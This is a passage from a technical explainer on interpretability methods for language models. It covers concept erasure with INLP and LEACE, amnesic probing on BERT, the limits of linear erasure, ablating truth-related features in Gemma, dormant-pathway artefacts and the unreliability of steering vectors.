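The researcher first concluded that GPT-2 relies on directions that separate the classes cleanly, even if activations differ little along them. This was backwards because the titles of two plots had been swapped. The classifier's direction separated the classes cleanly, while the RLACE direction, which affected the model much more, had the large difference in activations. The researcher then accepted Haghighatkhah and colleagues' explanation that a classifier is trained to find a clean boundary, while removing a concept requires removing the difference between the class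 means. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that GPT-2 spreads gender over many dimensions.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) provides the theory behind mean projection and introduces an improved method, least-squares concept erasure. Its main theorem is that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because probes use convex losses, such as cross-entropy, for which the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at that class's average score. If all classes have the same mean activation, they also have the same average score, and a constant guess can use that score for every input. No linear probe can therefore achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess.

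Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that separate the class means in the rescaled space, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, the result is

h − [ w·(h − μ) / (w·δ) ] δ

where μ is the mean of all activations and w is Σ⁻¹δ, the best weight vector. LEACE therefore reads the concept with w and subtracts it along δ. This is a rank-one edit, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) accordingly notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a binary concept.

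In the two-coordinate example, mean projection replaces the first coordinate with 0, while LEACE replaces it with 0.72 times the second coordinate. Both prevent linear probes from recovering truth, but the average squared change is 2.54 for mean projection and 1.15 for LEACE. The difference matters if a later layer reads formality from the first coordinate. That coordinate originally contained 0.6s, where s is the statement's formality, and it still contains 0.58s after LEACE but no s after mean projection. The two methods coincide when the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in all directions. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a steering direction from the activations is equivalent to LEACE under these conditions.

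Parity is a yes-or-no concept, so a single LEACE edit would stop linear probes from recovering it, even in the layers where INLP had not finished removing it after 256 directions. The number of INLP rounds therefore does not measure how many dimensions the concept occupies.

But a successful rank-one edit doesn't show that a concept occupies one dimension either, because the theorem holds however the network represents the concept. In the layer with one neuron for each of sixteen coloured shapes, red circles and red squares activate different neurons, yet a single LEACE edit gives red and non-red objects the same mean activation. All sixteen combinations still have different activations after the edit, so a nonlinear probe could still identify the red objects.

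### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiments on BERT with all three removal methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any intervention. Each control removes as many random directions as the method listed before it.

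| Property removed | INLP | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (41 classes) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing INLP's directions did less damage than removing random ones, so the test could not show that BERT uses those two properties. LEACE did more damage than its control for all three. So did mean projection, with accuracies of 79.5%, 65.4% and 86.9%. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the collapse under INLP suggests.

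When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back, accuracy rose to about 97% after LEACE or mean projection, compared with 87–97% after INLP. Accuracy ends up higher than before the intervention because the retraining in this control itself raises it. A full recovery is therefore weaker evidence of selectivity than it appears.

The removal method can also change where in the model a concept seems to matter. *LEACE* reports that erasing part of speech from one BERT layer at a time does the most damage at layer 11 when using LEACE, but at layer 6 when using INLP. INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed only 17. Linear probes read part of speech best in layers earlier than 11.

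After a concept is erased at one layer, later layers may recompute it from other tokens. Concept scrubbing addresses this by applying LEACE at every layer in order, fitting each edit to activations changed by the previous edits. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the class means, but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. The three methods ranked in the same order by loss on all three LLaMA models and four Pythia models. The choice of method can therefore greatly change how important a concept appears, even among methods that meet the same standard of completeness.

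### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE guarantees only that linear probes cannot recover the concept, and language models are not linear. A small MLP still recovered gender from word vectors with 85% accuracy after INLP had hidden it from linear classifiers, and with 82% accuracy after mean projection. A language model's later layers also contain MLP blocks, so they might recover an erased concept too. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can prevent all nonlinear recovery without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

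The guarantee also applies to average loss, not accuracy. Suppose that along some direction every false statement scores 0, while 90% of true statements score −1 and the other 10% score 9. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression can't use this direction to lower its average loss. Yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of the class. They propose a kind of multidimensional median instead, but it takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions.

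A concept can also remain readable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a linear classifier may be unable to predict gender across a whole dataset but still able to predict it among the biographies of nurses. This may explain a result in *LEACE*, where a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's activations. The classifier recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, and erasing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the activations with gender erased widened the gap again, to 0.158, even though gender was still unreadable across the dataset.

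### Side effects on other concepts

If two concepts are correlated, no method can completely remove one without damaging the other. Suppose most nurses in a dataset are women. If a linear probe's score matched "nurse" exactly, women would have a higher average score than men, so the score would contain information about gender. After all linear information about gender was erased, the score could no longer match "nurse" exactly. The amount of damage depends on the data. In the experiment on biographies, erasing gender lowered the accuracy of profession prediction only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

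In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both requirements in BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". They intervened on whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and checked for side effects on the grammatical number of the nearer noun ("keys"). They scored the results from 0 to 1 using separate probes, trained on data in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent. When the goal was to remove the subject's number, completeness was 1 if the probe gave singular and plural equal probability. Selectivity was 1 if the prediction for the nearer noun stayed the same.

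At the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, and RLACE scored about the same. AlterRep, which uses INLP's probes to push the activation to the other class instead of deleting anything, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Methods that changed the activation to make a nonlinear probe misclassify it scored 0.73–0.89 for completeness but only 0.37–0.40 for selectivity. These methods did better in earlier layers and were the most reliable overall in layers 1 to 9.

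The low completeness of INLP may come partly from the measurement. Canby and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary activations and did not retrain them after the intervention. No real sentence corresponds to an activation for "boy" that is neither singular nor plural, but a probe that wasn't trained on such activations may still classify them confidently. The refit test has the opposite bias, since a new probe may find information in a form that the model's fixed later layers can't use. A convincing test of removal would use both kinds of probe.

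This is also a reason to swap a concept rather than delete it. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives the rest of the model a kind of activation that occurred in training, while deleting grammatical number may cause errors simply because the resulting activation is unusual.

### Truth features in Gemma

Even when ablating a direction changes a model's behaviour, the model may not use the parts of the direction that a probe relies on most. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, again in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with instructions to answer incorrectly. They ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give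 fewer than one.

They then ablated sets of 16 features at layer 20 and measured how often the answer flipped and how much the probe's score changed.

| Ablated | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features selected by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 40% |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
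| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as ablating the features high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. One reason is that alignment ignores whether a feature is ever active, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. An algorithm that took activity into account selected 16 features, and ablating them flipped nearly as many answers as ablating the whole direction. A probe can therefore help find the features that a model uses, but its weights alone identify them poorly.

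The difference between the sets is smaller on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe favoured. The study covers only one layer of one model.

These ablations may not have removed truth from the model's reasoning. In one test, ablating the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The proportion of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more honest. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features count as evidence for "True", so removing them favours "False". Setting each feature to zero rather than to its average value may add to this effect. Ablating the whole direction left 82% of answers unchanged, perhaps because the model had other routes to the same answers or was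 too confident in them for the ablation to change them.

### Interventions through dormant pathways

An intervention can also have the expected effect through an unintended mechanism. Jiang cites 2024 work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who showed that changing a subspace can alter the output as if a concept had changed, when the change is really acting through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

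Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second, which is 0 for all ordinary text. A researcher studies the direction (0.71, 0.71), along which a probe separates true from false perfectly. To test it, the researcher takes a false statement, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along this direction with that of a true statement, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active, so the output changes. The direction therefore seems to be how the model represents truth, even though the model never uses either coordinate to represent truth on ordinary text.

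Testing the parts separately would expose the error. Swapping the first coordinate alone has no effect on the output, and swapping the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both statements. In a real model, the dormant part may be spread over many coordinates and much harder to separate. The risk of this error is greatest when researchers search for directions by their effect on the output, as in the work on truth cones, because the search favours any direction that changes the answer.

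### Why steering vectors are unreliable

Steering adds a concept instead of removing it, usually by adding a difference-of-means vector to the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that steering works on average for many behaviours, but that on some prompts it has no effect or the opposite one, and some behaviours hardly respond at all. This variation is unexpected if a concept is one direction with the same effect everywhere. Strong steering can also make the text worse.

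Braun studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality, which earlier work had used to steer Llama 2-7B-Chat with mixed success. The steering vector is the average, across questions, of the activation for the answer with the behaviour minus the activation for the answer without it. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

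Negated statements show why agreement between the differences should matter. In layers where truth moves the activation along (1, 2) for affirmative statements and (1, −2) for negated ones, the average direction is (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with either direction is only 0.45, so adding it produces an activation that resembles neither that of a true affirmative statement nor that of a true negated one. Braun offers a similar interpretation, that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

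The evidence for this is a correlation across behaviours, which could have other explanations. For example, the questions for one behaviour may mix several concepts under one label, each with its own clean direction. Braun also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others. Changing the prompts is therefore unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer.
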